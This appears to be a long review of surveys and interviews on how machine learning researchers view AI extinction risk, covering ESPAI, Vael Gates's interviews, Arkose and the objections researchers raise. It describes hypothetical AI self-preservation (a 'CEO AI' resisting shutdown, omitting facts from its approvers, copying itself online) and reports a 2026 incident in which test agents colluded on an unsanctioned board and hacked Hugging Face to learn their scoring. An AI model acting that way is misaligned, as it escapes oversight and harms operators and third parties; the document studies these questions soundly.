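In the 2023 ESPAI round, Grace and colleagues took a more direct approach by showing some respondents a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI system gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then asked whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard the problem is.

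Of the respondents, 41% called the problem very important and another 13% called it one of the most important in the field, for a total of 54%. A majority, 57%, thought it was harder than other problems in AI, including 21% who chose "much harder". But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

One commentator, in the blog post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, found it "crazy" not to count alignment among the field's most important problems. The same discussion includes a remark by the mathematician Richard Hamming that helps make sense of the survey answers. He said a problem's importance depends on having "a reasonable attack", not on its consequences. By that standard, time travel isn't an important problem in physics, however much it would change the world. A researcher who thinks alignment matters enormously, but sees no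 promising way to make progress on it before the dangerous systems exist, could sensibly work on something else.

That would fit the large share who called the problem hard, though Grace and colleagues didn't ask for reasons. Some respondents may have thought that plenty of people were already working on it. Even people who are very worried often reason this way. Attendees at the 2026 summit leaned very slightly, on average, towards putting fewer resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because those who expected AGI later wanted to shift effort elsewhere.

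The 54% also doesn't show how many respondents accept the case for extinction risk. Russell's argument applies equally to a recommendation system that maximises clicks and shows people rubbish, and a respondent could call that a very important problem without expecting it to kill anyone. Respondents had also just read a summary of the argument without a counterargument. There was no comparison group that also read an objection, so we can't tell how much this affected the answers.

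### Whether concern comes from misunderstanding AI

In Field's account, some researchers are unconcerned because they don't know the safety literature. Many ESPAI respondents have a rather similar theory about people who are concerned. These are the full answers to the 2023 question about how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research:

| Answer | Share |
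|---|---|
| Almost entirely | 10.7% |
| To a large extent | 44% |
| Somewhat | 29.1% |
| Not much | 14.6% |
| Hardly at all | 1.6% |

Only about 16% said misunderstanding played a minor part, compared with about 55% in the top two rows. These answers show what researchers believe about why other people worry, and those beliefs may well be wrong. Like Field's correlation, the answers don't settle who is right. The question also didn't specify whose concerns it meant, so a respondent could have been thinking of a relative whose worries come from films about robots, or of Geoffrey Hinton, and the answer would mean something quite different in each case.

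The result still matters for anyone trying to talk to researchers about extinction risk, because many of them will probably start by assuming that a worried person has misunderstood the technology. A speaker who gets a technical detail wrong will confirm that assumption, and the audience may not listen to the rest.

### Language researchers in 2022 and what they thought of their colleagues

Agreement with a strong claim about catastrophe was already fairly common before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP) for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed with a statement calling it "plausible" that AI systems could make decisions this century that lead to a disaster at least as severe as all-out nuclear war.

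The sample was small and not random. Michael and colleagues advertised on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference, and 37% of respondents found the survey through Twitter. They analysed 327 responses from people with at least two recent publications at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Americans made up 58% of the sample, compared with 35% of members of the field's main association.

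The wording drew many complaints. Some respondents said they would have agreed with something milder than nuclear war, so the 36% who agreed don't include people who are seriously concerned only about lesser disasters. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose their data, design and use. "Plausible" is also vague enough that two researchers who both put the chance at 2% could answer differently. Agreement doesn't imply a belief in extinction risk either, since a nuclear war might leave billions of people alive.

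Like ESPAI's respondents, many of these researchers were both hopeful and afraid. About 87% expected future NLP research to be good for the world, and 23% agreed with both this statement and the one about catastrophe.

Michael and colleagues also looked for groups of answers that tend to go together, and the groups they found don't closely match Field's two clusters. The most prominent group, about whether making models bigger will solve most problems, explained only 11.7% of the variation in answers. In another group, the belief that catastrophe is plausible went together with the views that most NLP research is dubious science and that work on explaining models is on the wrong track. This suggests that some researchers fear a disaster because they distrust the technology, rather than because they expect it to become a powerful agent. These researchers would be hard to identify using Field's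 questionnaire, since someone can think of AI purely as a tool and still think it dangerous.

The most unusual part of the survey asked respondents to predict how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. They were sometimes badly wrong:

| Statement, shortened | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
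| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
| Language models trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 49% | 51% |

Some of these errors may come from guesswork. Respondents chose from five bands, such as 40% to 60%, and someone with no idea would probably pick the middle one. That would put average predictions near 50%, which is far off when the true figure is 17% but accurate when it is 51%. Respondents also seemed to judge their colleagues well on whether AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, but 58% agreed, so a guess in the middle would have been nearly as accurate.

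Still, the error about scaling was the largest in the survey, and guesswork probably doesn't explain all of it. Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion, much of it on social media, makes some opinions more prominent than their support in the field justifies. They add that because of such errors, a young researcher may avoid a topic they consider important, thinking their colleagues don't value it. If that happens with catastrophic risk, worried researchers will keep quiet and each will go on thinking that hardly anyone else is worried.

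## Interviews in which the risk argument was put to researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, held 97 conversations with researchers, who could object to an argument and hear a reply, unlike in a questionnaire. Gates explained the alignment problem and the argument from instrumental incentives, asked the researchers what they thought, and often argued back. A little over half accepted each argument at some point in the conversation, though that count is generous.

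### How Gates ran the interviews

According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of the interviewees at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML and added five whom others had recommended. Most were early in their careers. The median age was about 30, and 38 of the 97 were PhD students. Eighty-seven were men, and 57 worked in the United States.

The emailed invitation offered payment and described a study of how AI researchers "perceive AI and the future of the field". It gave two sample questions, one about AI's largest benefits and risks, but didn't mention AI safety or extinction, so strong feelings about extinction probably had little effect on who replied. Gates remembers a response rate usually below 5%, which would mean more than 1,800 invitations for the 92 interviews. Gates thinks this way of recruiting favoured friendly, sociable people who had time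 and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn the money. Friendly people may be quicker to agree with an interviewer.

The conversations took place on Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. In a talk at Stanford that June, Gates (2022) described the usual order of questions. Researchers first named what most excited and worried them about AI, then imagined the world at least 50 years ahead. The three core questions came next, followed by policy questions if time allowed. As in the UCL survey, people named their own worries before anyone suggested extinction to them.

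For the first core question, Gates described the field's progress from 2012 to GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, and asked researchers to suppose that the field kept gaining money, talent and better hardware. Gates then asked whether this would ever produce systems general enough to replace all human jobs, including a chief executive's, and if so, when.

Gates then used the imaginary "CEO AI" as the example for both risk arguments. To explain the alignment problem, Gates supposed that someone tells it to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Engineers find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematics that a system can optimise, and may still do so when systems are far more capable. Gates then asked about the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, "and this is dangerous".

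On instrumental incentives, Gates asked about the claim that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, again ending with "and this is dangerous". In the example, the CEO AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. If it needs human approval and the humans want a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever would make them refuse.

Each question combines a prediction with a judgement about danger, and a researcher may accept only the prediction. When Gates put the second question to the Stanford audience, one person typed "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger," which is hard to classify as simply for or against.

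Gates also debated the objections. If a researcher said that people could physically stop a dangerous system, Gates would reply that a system as good at reasoning as a person might anticipate this and copy itself to the internet first. Other researchers pointed out that humans have alignment problems with each other. Gates answered that most humans have much less power than such a system might, and resemble each other far more than they would resemble an AI. Gates tried to steer conversations away from consciousness, reasoning that an AI could be dangerous without being conscious. Debating the objections gave researchers a better chance to think the argument through than a questionnaire would, but their final answers depend partly on how well Gates argued.

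### How many researchers accepted the arguments

To count the answers, Gates and an assistant read the transcripts and tagged what people had said. One person could receive both a "valid" and an "invalid" tag for the same argument. The published counts of people who accepted an argument include everyone who ever called it valid. The last column of the table shows the counts without those who also called it invalid.

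| Argument | People with an answer | Called it valid at some point | Never called it invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 95 | 55 (58%) | 37 (39%) |
| Instrumental incentives | 91 | 55 (60%) | 40 (44%) |

At least 18 people therefore called the alignment argument both valid and invalid, and at least 15 said both about the instrumental incentives argument. People who objected but were persuaded by Gates's reply should count as accepting the argument, unlike people who agreed at first and then spotted a flaw, but the totals don't distinguish between them. It's safest to say that researchers were split, with acceptance between about 40% and 60%.

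Fewer people accepted both arguments. Of the 68 academics who answered on each, 44% called both valid at some point, and people in industry were slightly less likely to do so.

Gates told the Stanford audience that researchers had been "much less agreeable" about instrumental incentives than about the earlier questions, but the final count for that argument is no lower. The difference may be because Gates was speaking from interim results. Researchers may also have resisted the argument for longer before conceding that it had some merit, which the tags may not show.

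On the first core question, 73 of the 97 interviewees said at some point that advanced AI would arrive eventually. Of those, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later still, while 28% gave a very wide range (some people gave more than one answer). Thirty people said at some point that it would never arrive, but nine of them also gave a date. The analysts checked four of these nine conversations, and in each the person said "never" first, so a few people seem to have dropped that position during the interview.

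About 76% of interviewees had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment, though Gates notes that people who had heard of alignment couldn't necessarily define it. Of the roughly 57 people who hadn't heard of alignment, 30 (about 53%) called the alignment argument valid, compared with about 63% of the roughly 40 who had. Chance could easily produce a ten-point gap between groups this small.

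Every interviewee had just heard the argument from someone who knew it well, yet 40 of the 95 who answered never called it valid. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but a good deal of the disagreement evidently remains after a first explanation.

Gates also asked 55 of the researchers whether they would work on alignment, and counted three who already did, 13 who were interested with reservations and 35 who said no. Gates asked the question more often in later interviews and tended to skip it with people who rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. The 13 interested researchers are 24% of those asked but only 13% of all interviewees, and the true share is probably closer to 13%.

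### Which researchers were more sympathetic

Gates counted researchers as sympathetic if they called both arguments valid, and looked for traits associated with sympathy. Maheen Shermohammed did the statistical analysis.

Among 67 people at universities, those at higher-ranked institutions were more sympathetic to the risk arguments, with a correlation of 0.37. People who rejected the arguments also had a lower average h-index, a measure that rises with the number of a researcher's papers and how often others cite them. If these results hold, the arguments don't appeal mainly to people on the margins of the field.

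These links between researchers' traits and their sympathy for the risk argument may not hold. If university rank and sympathy were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation this strong about once in 500 tries. But testing many pairs of traits makes it more likely that at least one will show such a correlation by chance. Under a common, strict correction for this, the result would be significant only if Gates and Shermohammed had made 27 comparisons or fewer, and Gates mentions working through "dozens of graphs and correlations". Another reason for caution is that seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes in ESPAI's much larger 2023 sample.

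Gates described believing that advanced AI will arrive as "approximately a prerequisite" for concern, which makes sense because both arguments are about systems that doubters don't expect to exist. Having heard of AI safety or alignment was also weakly associated with sympathy for the arguments. Age and whether a researcher worked at a university or in industry made no clear difference.

Subfield may matter too. Among researchers whose public profiles placed them in computer vision, 57% never accepted the alignment argument, compared with 30% in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. People who train systems this way have often seen the problem on a small scale. Gates's talk included the example of a boat in a racing game whose designers rewarded it for points. It learned to circle in one corner of the course, where it could collect points forever without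 finishing the race.

That explanation is plausible, but the data supporting it are weak. Each of the two groups had only about 19 people, and the results depend on how people were sorted. Among people who described their own field as deep learning, 55% rejected the alignment argument, compared with 35% of those whose profiles listed deep learning. Gates calls the subfield results "chaotic" and says they shouldn't be trusted.

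### What researchers reported months later

Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 (95%) replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take some new action in their work.

The belief question allowed only yes or no and didn't ask how the person's beliefs had changed. A researcher who left the interview newly convinced that alignment is a confused idea could truthfully answer yes. Researchers who had accepted the arguments were no more likely to report a lasting effect than those who hadn't, which would be surprising if the effect were mainly greater concern. The 51% who answered yes reported a lasting effect, but that figure can't be treated as the share whom Gates persuaded.

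The best predictor of whether researchers reported a lasting effect months later was whether they had said in the interview that they had changed their mind about anything, with a correlation of 0.49. Gates asked this towards the end of some interviews. Of the 58 people with an answer, 24 said yes, 22 said no and 12 were ambiguous. The 24 make up 41% of those with an answer, but Gates had avoided asking people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds. Of all 97 interviewees, the 24 make up a quarter.

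None of the 12 who acted had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, but the numbers are too small to show that such interest doesn't predict action. Even if the two were unrelated, there would be more than a one in ten chance that none of the 13 interested people would be among the 12 who acted. Gates also doesn't know what most of the new actions were.

The follow-up had no comparison group. Several impressive AI systems, including the image generator DALL-E 2 and the language model PaLM, appeared in April and May 2022, between the interviews and the follow-up. Some researchers may have changed their views because of these systems but attributed the change to the interview. Gates could have separated the two influences by interviewing a second random group about an unrelated topic, such as publishing habits, and then asking both groups how worried they were about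 advanced AI.

### A friendly interviewer who believed the argument

Gates was not a neutral interviewer. When the Stanford audience asked what worried Gates most, Gates named existential risk and said there was "a very good possibility" of dying early because of advanced AI. Interviewees could probably guess this from the way Gates answered their objections. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compares the interviews to therapy and says that the relationship between the two people affects openness, apart from the strength of the arguments. Gates offers this as advice to anyone who wants to continue the project, but it is also a reason for caution in using the interviews to measure opinion, because polite interviewees have some reason to find merit in an argument when a friendly believer is paying them for their time.

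Some researchers may have agreed with the interviewer out of politeness, but the pressure to be polite can't have been overwhelming, since about four in ten never accepted either particular argument. Randomly assigning half the researchers to a second, openly sceptical interviewer would have shown how many agreed out of politeness.

The tagging is another weakness, because one person did most of it, knowing what the study was about, and Gates made occasional corrections without checking every tag. Other researchers could fix this fairly easily, since 83 interviewees agreed to share anonymised transcripts. Two people who didn't know the study's purpose could tag them separately, and their rate of agreement would show how reliable the counts are.

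The interviews are also old. The main series of 86 ran from 2 February to 4 March 2022, nearly nine months before ChatGPT appeared. Russia invaded Ukraine during those weeks, and some researchers brought up the war, which Gates thinks may have made the world seem less stable to them. It's hard to guess how researchers would respond to the same interviews today. Interviewees who believed that advanced AI would come were more likely to accept the arguments, and many more researchers probably believe it now, so acceptance might be higher. But ESPAI's respondents didn't become more worried when they began to expect HLMI sooner.

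### Which texts researchers liked

Later in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns tested written and recorded versions of the case for AI safety on about 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences (*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, 2022). The researchers all went through the same eight texts and talks in the same order, which would take about three and a half hours at the suggested pace. They rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. The table ranks the eight by the three ratings combined.

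| Rank | Author | Text or talk | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | "More Is Different for AI" | 3rd |
| 2 | Vael Gates | "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | 7th |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 2nd |
| 4 | John Schulman | "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 8th |
| 5 | Stuart Russell | "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1st |
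| 6 | Paul Christiano | "Current work in AI Alignment" | 6th |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 5th |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | 4th |

Gates concludes that researchers preferred material aimed at a machine learning audience, which tended to be more technical, less philosophical and written by machine learning researchers. The last three items in the table are favourites in the effective altruism movement, so its members may be poor judges of what will appeal to these researchers.

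The exact order of the items means little. When people rated how much they liked each one, Steinhardt's averaged 5.7 and Gates's 5.4, and a reader who tested the difference found that chance would produce a gap that large or larger about 29% of the time. The difference between the top and bottom items is more believable. Tiredness doesn't explain it, since the last two items in the reading order came second and fourth.

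The reason for the preference is much less clear. Authorship could explain it, since respondents saw the names and often complained that they wanted to hear from AI researchers. But Gates, who isn't one, came second, and Christiano, who had done machine learning research at OpenAI, came sixth. Technical content and tone could also matter. Respondents disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence and "realistic" rather than "speculative" claims.

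The researchers may also have disliked the conclusion. Readers pointed out in an online discussion with Gates and Burns that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. The two lowest-rated items argue for the danger most directly. A researcher who thinks the danger is far-fetched will naturally give higher marks to a text that hardly raises it, regardless of its author or style.

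Gates's talk is the best evidence against this last explanation, because it deals with alignment and existential risk throughout and still did well. But it may have done well for other reasons. It reports what other machine learning researchers think, including their objections, which may appeal to an audience of machine learning researchers. The respondents also hadn't yet been paid, and probably knew that Gates was running the survey. Gates replies that they seemed quite happy to criticise the talk in their written comments.

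The eight items differ in author, content and tone all at once, so no analysis of the ratings could separate the explanations. One reader suggested keeping the texts the same and swapping the authors' names. Editors could also prepare a technical and a philosophical version of one argument, both ending with the same claim about extinction, and randomly give each researcher one version under one of two names. If the name changed the ratings and the style didn't, authorship would be the better explanation.

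Even that experiment would measure only approval. Gates and Burns didn't ask whether any of the texts had changed readers' minds, and readers can find a text agreeable because it requires so little of them. Rankings also depend on which other texts are included. Russell's essay came fifth of eight here, but respondents in Field's survey liked it best of four.

### Opinions before and after a public talk

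In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made the case for extinction risk at a public event at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes, talked for 35 minutes with the physicist and educator Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

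Unlike Gates's follow-up, the Harvard survey recorded whether people's estimates rose or fell. The mean estimated probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose by about six percentage points, from about 50%. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same probability band, 29 moved up and six moved down. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down, though, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes, two people are weak evidence. Gates also found a faint hint that interviewees new to AI safety were more likely to report a lasting effect.

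The Harvard results can't be generalized to machine learning researchers, because the audience was self-selected and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers of any kind. The second poll was anonymous, but everyone answered it just after hearing Soares, when social pressure to agree with him would have been strongest, and nobody asked them again months later.

### Arkose's calls with researchers

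Gates went on to found Arkose, a non-profit that continued the one-to-one conversations, but with the aim of recruiting experienced machine learning professionals into AI safety research. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held calls with 311 of these professionals, lasting 37 minutes on average. Staff introduced catastrophic and existential risks, discussed research close to the person's own, and suggested jobs or funding. Almost all of them (96%) had only one call.

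About half of the participants filled in a feedback form immediately afterwards, and 78% of those (about 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call) said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. For most of them the effect was modest. When Arkose had feedback from 86 people, 61.6% said the call had sped up their involvement by up to three months, 13.9% said by three to twelve months, and 3.5% reported a significant change of direction.

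These answers were predictions made minutes after a conversation with someone who hoped the participant would get involved. There is little evidence of what participants did afterwards. After 223 calls, Arkose had received 12 replies to a form it sends six months after each call. Five of the respondents had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they wouldn't otherwise have done. People with something to report were probably more likely to reply, so the rates among all participants could be far lower.

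The participants were also a more selected group than Gates's interviewees. Arkose chose whom to email partly by who seemed likely to be interested, and only 2.3% responded. AI safety organisations referred other participants. Still, Arkose reports that direct emails accounted for 62% of its calls, and that staff judged 46% of the people on those calls to have no prior knowledge of AI safety.

Arkose's published figures don't include how many participants accepted the case for extinction risk, so they can't be used to update the counts from 2022. After such a call, a researcher could join a project on making models more reliable without believing that AI might end humanity. Arkose's staff often stressed that AI safety was a serious field with publications and funding. Arkose closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money.

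## The reasons researchers give for dismissal, concern and disengagement

Most of the reasons on record come from two sources. Vael Gates and an assistant tagged the objections that came up in 97 interviews from early 2022. Field later asked survey respondents to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, and to say what they found implausible in the passage they had just read. Both sources are better evidence of which reasons exist than of how common they are, because the interview tags count only people who raised a point, not everyone who held it, and Field printed a selection of answers without saying how many people gave each.

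### Advanced AI is far off or impossible

In *Interviews*, those who thought humanity would never build advanced AI most often said they couldn't see it happening based on current progress. Others told Gates that human creativity or biology is special, that a machine would need a body and perhaps a childhood like ours, or that researchers would first have to understand the brain. One of Field's respondents wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!"

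According to *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), Littman, a machine learning professor at Brown University, thinks machines will probably become as smart as humans at some point, but that this is very far off. He doesn't consider work on long-term AI risk valuable.

Gates has some sympathy with the case for waiting. Someone who worried about AI in the 1950s knew nothing of deep learning, the method behind today's systems, and could hardly have made progress on its safety. If advanced AI is still several breakthroughs away, safety researchers today may be studying the wrong kind of system. Another of Field's respondents objected to forecasts that extend a trend, since extending the trend in computer chips would eventually imply transistors smaller than the Planck length, a scale at which known physics breaks down.

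Gates answered people who thought advanced AI was impossible by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding brains, and that engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. The usual reply to people who think it is possible but distant is that safety research also takes time. If the research needs 20 years and there is a one in five chance that advanced AI arrives within 20 years, then research that starts today has a one in five chance of finishing too late, and each year of delay raises that chance. The disagreement is mainly factual, about how soon such systems will arrive and whether early research would still apply to them. But people who agree on those facts can still disagree about priorities, because one may think a one in five chance is small enough to leave for later.

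### Designers will test and correct their systems

Several common objections to the alignment argument express trust in ordinary engineering. Interviewees said that developers would solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work, that they would test a system and add safeguards before releasing it, or that they wouldn't give it a badly designed objective. Some added that alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

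This view has considerable merit. A company can't sell an assistant that misreads its customers' wishes, so it has a commercial reason to fix the problem. Aircraft engineers made flying very safe by investigating and correcting failures, without ever writing down everything that passengers value. Slightly wrong goals may not matter in an AI system if its remaining mistakes are small enough for people to notice and repair.

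People who worry about extinction usually reply that nobody can run the most important test. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website of Nate Soares's book, argues that developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them, and that the alignment must then hold under conditions they could never thoroughly test. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares this problem to King Lear's, who had to decide how much power to give each daughter while he was still king. A system may likewise behave well while people are in charge and differently once they aren't. It also warns that tests on today's systems may be a poor guide to later ones with more human-like abilities, much as tests on mice may not predict results in people.

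That reply is strongest if AI goes from harmless to overwhelming in one step. If systems gain power gradually, developers should see some failures while they can still recover from them, as aircraft engineers did. The dispute is therefore largely about two factual questions: how well a system's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour when it has more freedom, and how abruptly that freedom will grow.

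### People can switch a system off

In Field's survey, 35% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Another respondent named almost the same statement as the top misconception about catastrophic risk. The statement has a physical basis, since AI systems run on computers in buildings people own, with electricity people supply. Some interviewees suggested that designers could also avoid telling a system that it can be shut down. Gates replied that a system able to deal with the real world would probably work this out, because it would see people shutting machines down all the time.

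Another reply is that people could become too dependent on AI systems to turn them off, even if the systems never outwit anyone. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, describes a scenario he had found in the work of several safety researchers. Companies and governments gradually hand their decisions to AI systems. By the time people realise that they can't tell whether to trust these systems, turning them off would be economically devastating, and those who had profited from them would sideline anyone who proposed it. For example, a bank that had dismissed everyone who knew how to assess a loan could still turn off its software, but it would have to stop lending.

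Part of this dispute is about the word "can". Someone who says that people can always switch off an AI may mean that it is physically possible, while a critic who disagrees may mean that nobody in charge would do it in time. The factual question is whether operators would notice the danger while they could still switch the AI off without much disruption.

### Intelligence doesn't bring a drive for power

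One of Field's respondents wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal," meaning that a system can have a great deal of one without the other. The respondent also described large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as having "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". On this view, people fear power-seeking machines because they imagine machines as people. Humans developed ambition along with intelligence because they evolved while competing for food, mates and status, but machines have no such history and engineers don't need to give them one.

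Gates's interviewees who rejected the argument from instrumental incentives most often said that designers wouldn't give an AI an objective that made such incentives a problem, or that people or other AI systems would oversee it.

The argument from instrumental incentives, however, assumes only a system that plans towards a goal and does better by keeping its options open, not one with ambition. *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk* summarises Carlsmith's report on AI that seeks power for this reason. One commenter on the talk doubted that many people understand the main theorems often cited in support, or know which environments they apply to, although the AI alignment community had highly praised the work. The warning is fair because a theorem about an ideal planner in a simple environment may not apply to a network that learned to predict text.

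Some of the disagreement comes from the word "goal". Staying switched on does little to help a chatbot answer a single question, but it does more to help an agent (a system that plans and carries out a series of actions) finish a month-long project. This is true even if neither system wants anything in the human sense. The factual question is whether training produces systems that plan in this way and, if so, whether oversight can control the harmful plans.

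### The scenario is untestable or lacks a mechanism

After reading a passage about AI risk, one of Field's respondents complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." The complaint is dismissive in tone, but it has a serious objection about method behind it. A worried person can count an AI system's misbehavior as confirmation, and can explain good behavior by saying that the system isn't capable enough yet or is hiding its intentions. If nothing that could happen before the catastrophe would count against the claim, a scientist has good reason to distrust it.

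A milder version of this criticism is that the claim is too vague to work with. Seven interviewees said nobody could design safety measures for advanced AI without knowing what type people were going to build. Tim van Erven similarly complained that ESPAI doesn't specify how extinction would happen.

Field relates this to a distinction that Jacob Steinhardt, the machine learning researcher whose posts did best in Gates's test of reading materials, makes between engineering and philosophical approaches. People taking the engineering approach start with failures in existing systems and consider which will get worse. Those taking the philosophical approach use thought experiments to reason about very advanced systems without knowing many details. Researchers used to the engineering approach may not accept philosophical arguments as evidence at all.

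Replying that nobody can test the decisive conditions in advance partly concedes the objection. It is more convincing to say what the argument predicts about weaker systems. If a highly capable AI would deceive its testers undetected, a somewhat less capable one should attempt the same and get caught. If systems kept improving for years and careful researchers found no clumsy attempts at deception, worried people ought to become less worried. The dispute is mostly about standards of evidence, but also about priorities, because governments and companies have to decide how careful to be while the evidence is still poor.

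### Misuse and present harms matter more

Seventeen interviewees told Gates that misuse of AI worried them more than misaligned AI, and 11 said advanced AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks, which for some meant nuclear war. One of Field's respondents thought the most pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another said it was a misconception that catastrophe comes from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as fake news, growing inequality and autonomous weapons that make war more likely.

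The last respondent describes a different route to catastrophe, in which AI systems do roughly what their owners want and society deteriorates anyway. That answer shouldn't count as a dismissal of catastrophe.

Present harms have identifiable victims, and courts, regulators and engineers already have ways to reduce the harm. A researcher can be fairly sure of doing some good by making medical software less biased, but might spend decades trying to prevent an AI takeover that would never have happened.

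People worried about extinction tend to answer that the field is large enough to work on both extinction risk and present harms, and that some research helps with both. In the Stanford talk, Gates thought that research on making models robust might carry over to very advanced systems, but that most work on current risks, such as fairness, probably wouldn't. If so, the two kinds of work compete for people and money, and the dispute is mainly about priorities. It is also partly about whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, which neither Gates's interviews nor Field's survey measured.

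### How AI systems in 2026 bear on these objections

Researchers who said "I can't see it from current progress" were talking about AI in early 2022, when Gates's main example of an impressive system was GPT-3. This objection has weakened more than any other since then. ESPAI respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2060 in the 2022 round and by 2042 in the 2024 round. Researchers can still doubt that existing methods will reach that level, as most of Field's respondents did, and those who think intelligence requires a living body have less reason to change their minds.

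The lack of examples has also become a weaker objection. In June 2022, Gates told the Stanford audience that nothing like instrumental incentives arose in current systems because they weren't good enough at reasoning. Some interviewees said they would need to see such examples before they took an interest in alignment research. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the company Hugging Face. The podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, with an investigator of the incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, includes the quotation "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

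METR's August 2026 report on the investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. This looks a lot like the alignment problem, because the agents pursued a score in a way their designers hadn't intended. The attack also makes it harder to argue that systems built on language models can't act as agents. But OpenAI had set them a hacking test, so the attack isn't evidence that AI systems turn to hacking unprompted. Curiosity about a scoring system is also different from resisting shutdown, which remains the more disputed part of the argument from instrumental incentives.

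The incident also complicates the objections about testing and switching off. The harm happened during a test, so testing before release doesn't guarantee safety. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but the company didn't find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, when it moved to contain them. An off switch is little help until someone knows which system to switch off. A sceptic could answer that the company did find the cause and that engineers will learn from the failure, as they did with aircraft.

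People who think misuse matters more have no reason to change their view, because agents that can break into a company by themselves would be at least as dangerous if a criminal used them to do it.

### Why some researchers are concerned

The difficulty of specifying goals is the best-documented reason for concern. Gates said that many researchers agreed with the alignment argument partly because they already see similar problems in current systems. For them, the argument is about what happens when a familiar problem occurs in a much more powerful system.

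Duvenaud gives a fuller account in his interview with Gates, though he calls himself "a hanger-on to the AI safety world" and doesn't represent the average researcher. He describes humans as primates that were very slightly smarter than the others and very slightly misaligned with the others' interests. "And now it does not matter what any monkey does," he says, because monkeys have no say in whether people build them a zoo or use their jungle for something else. The comparison shows how a small difference in ability and values could permanently remove a species' influence. It leaves out that monkeys never designed or tested humans, as people do with AI. People who trust engineering are counting on that advantage.

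His second worry is opacity. In the scenario he describes, most of civilisation's decisions pass to systems whose workings people can't see and whose reliability they can't judge. Opacity makes the other problems worse, because a developer who can't inspect what a system has learned can judge it only by its behaviour, which may change once the system has more power.

Duvenaud was also uneasy about speed. In February 2022 he guessed that expensive AI systems would do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well within five or ten years. They would become cheap after another five or ten years, and then "everything will change really quickly". He added that it might well take 10 or 20 years longer. Beliefs about speed seem to affect both how people feel and what they are willing to do. Gates notes that the three interviewees already working on alignment all expected advanced AI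 within 50 years. Nobody who consistently said it would never arrive was interested in working on alignment.

Competition can make companies or states release systems before they understand them, and it puts anyone who slows down alone at a disadvantage. Duvenaud expected a huge economic incentive to replace people wherever possible, because people are "unruly, and messy, and unreliable". The analysts gave only three interviewees a tag for racing between developers, but they applied those extra tags unsystematically, so the true number could be much higher. The belief that rivals won't wait leads some researchers to conclude that everyone is in danger, but it can also persuade people that their own country should hurry. One of Field's respondents complained that the United States was restricting AI development while "enemy nations" were overtaking it.

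Some concern about permanent loss of control is about governments more than escaping machines. Duvenaud feared a dictatorship like North Korea's that never ends, which he thought could happen without AI but would be easier to maintain with it. He wondered why people in AI safety don't talk more about runaway governments. Someone with this fear could give a high probability of severe disempowerment when answering ESPAI's main extinction question. In an interview, the same person might seem to believe that misuse is the bigger problem.

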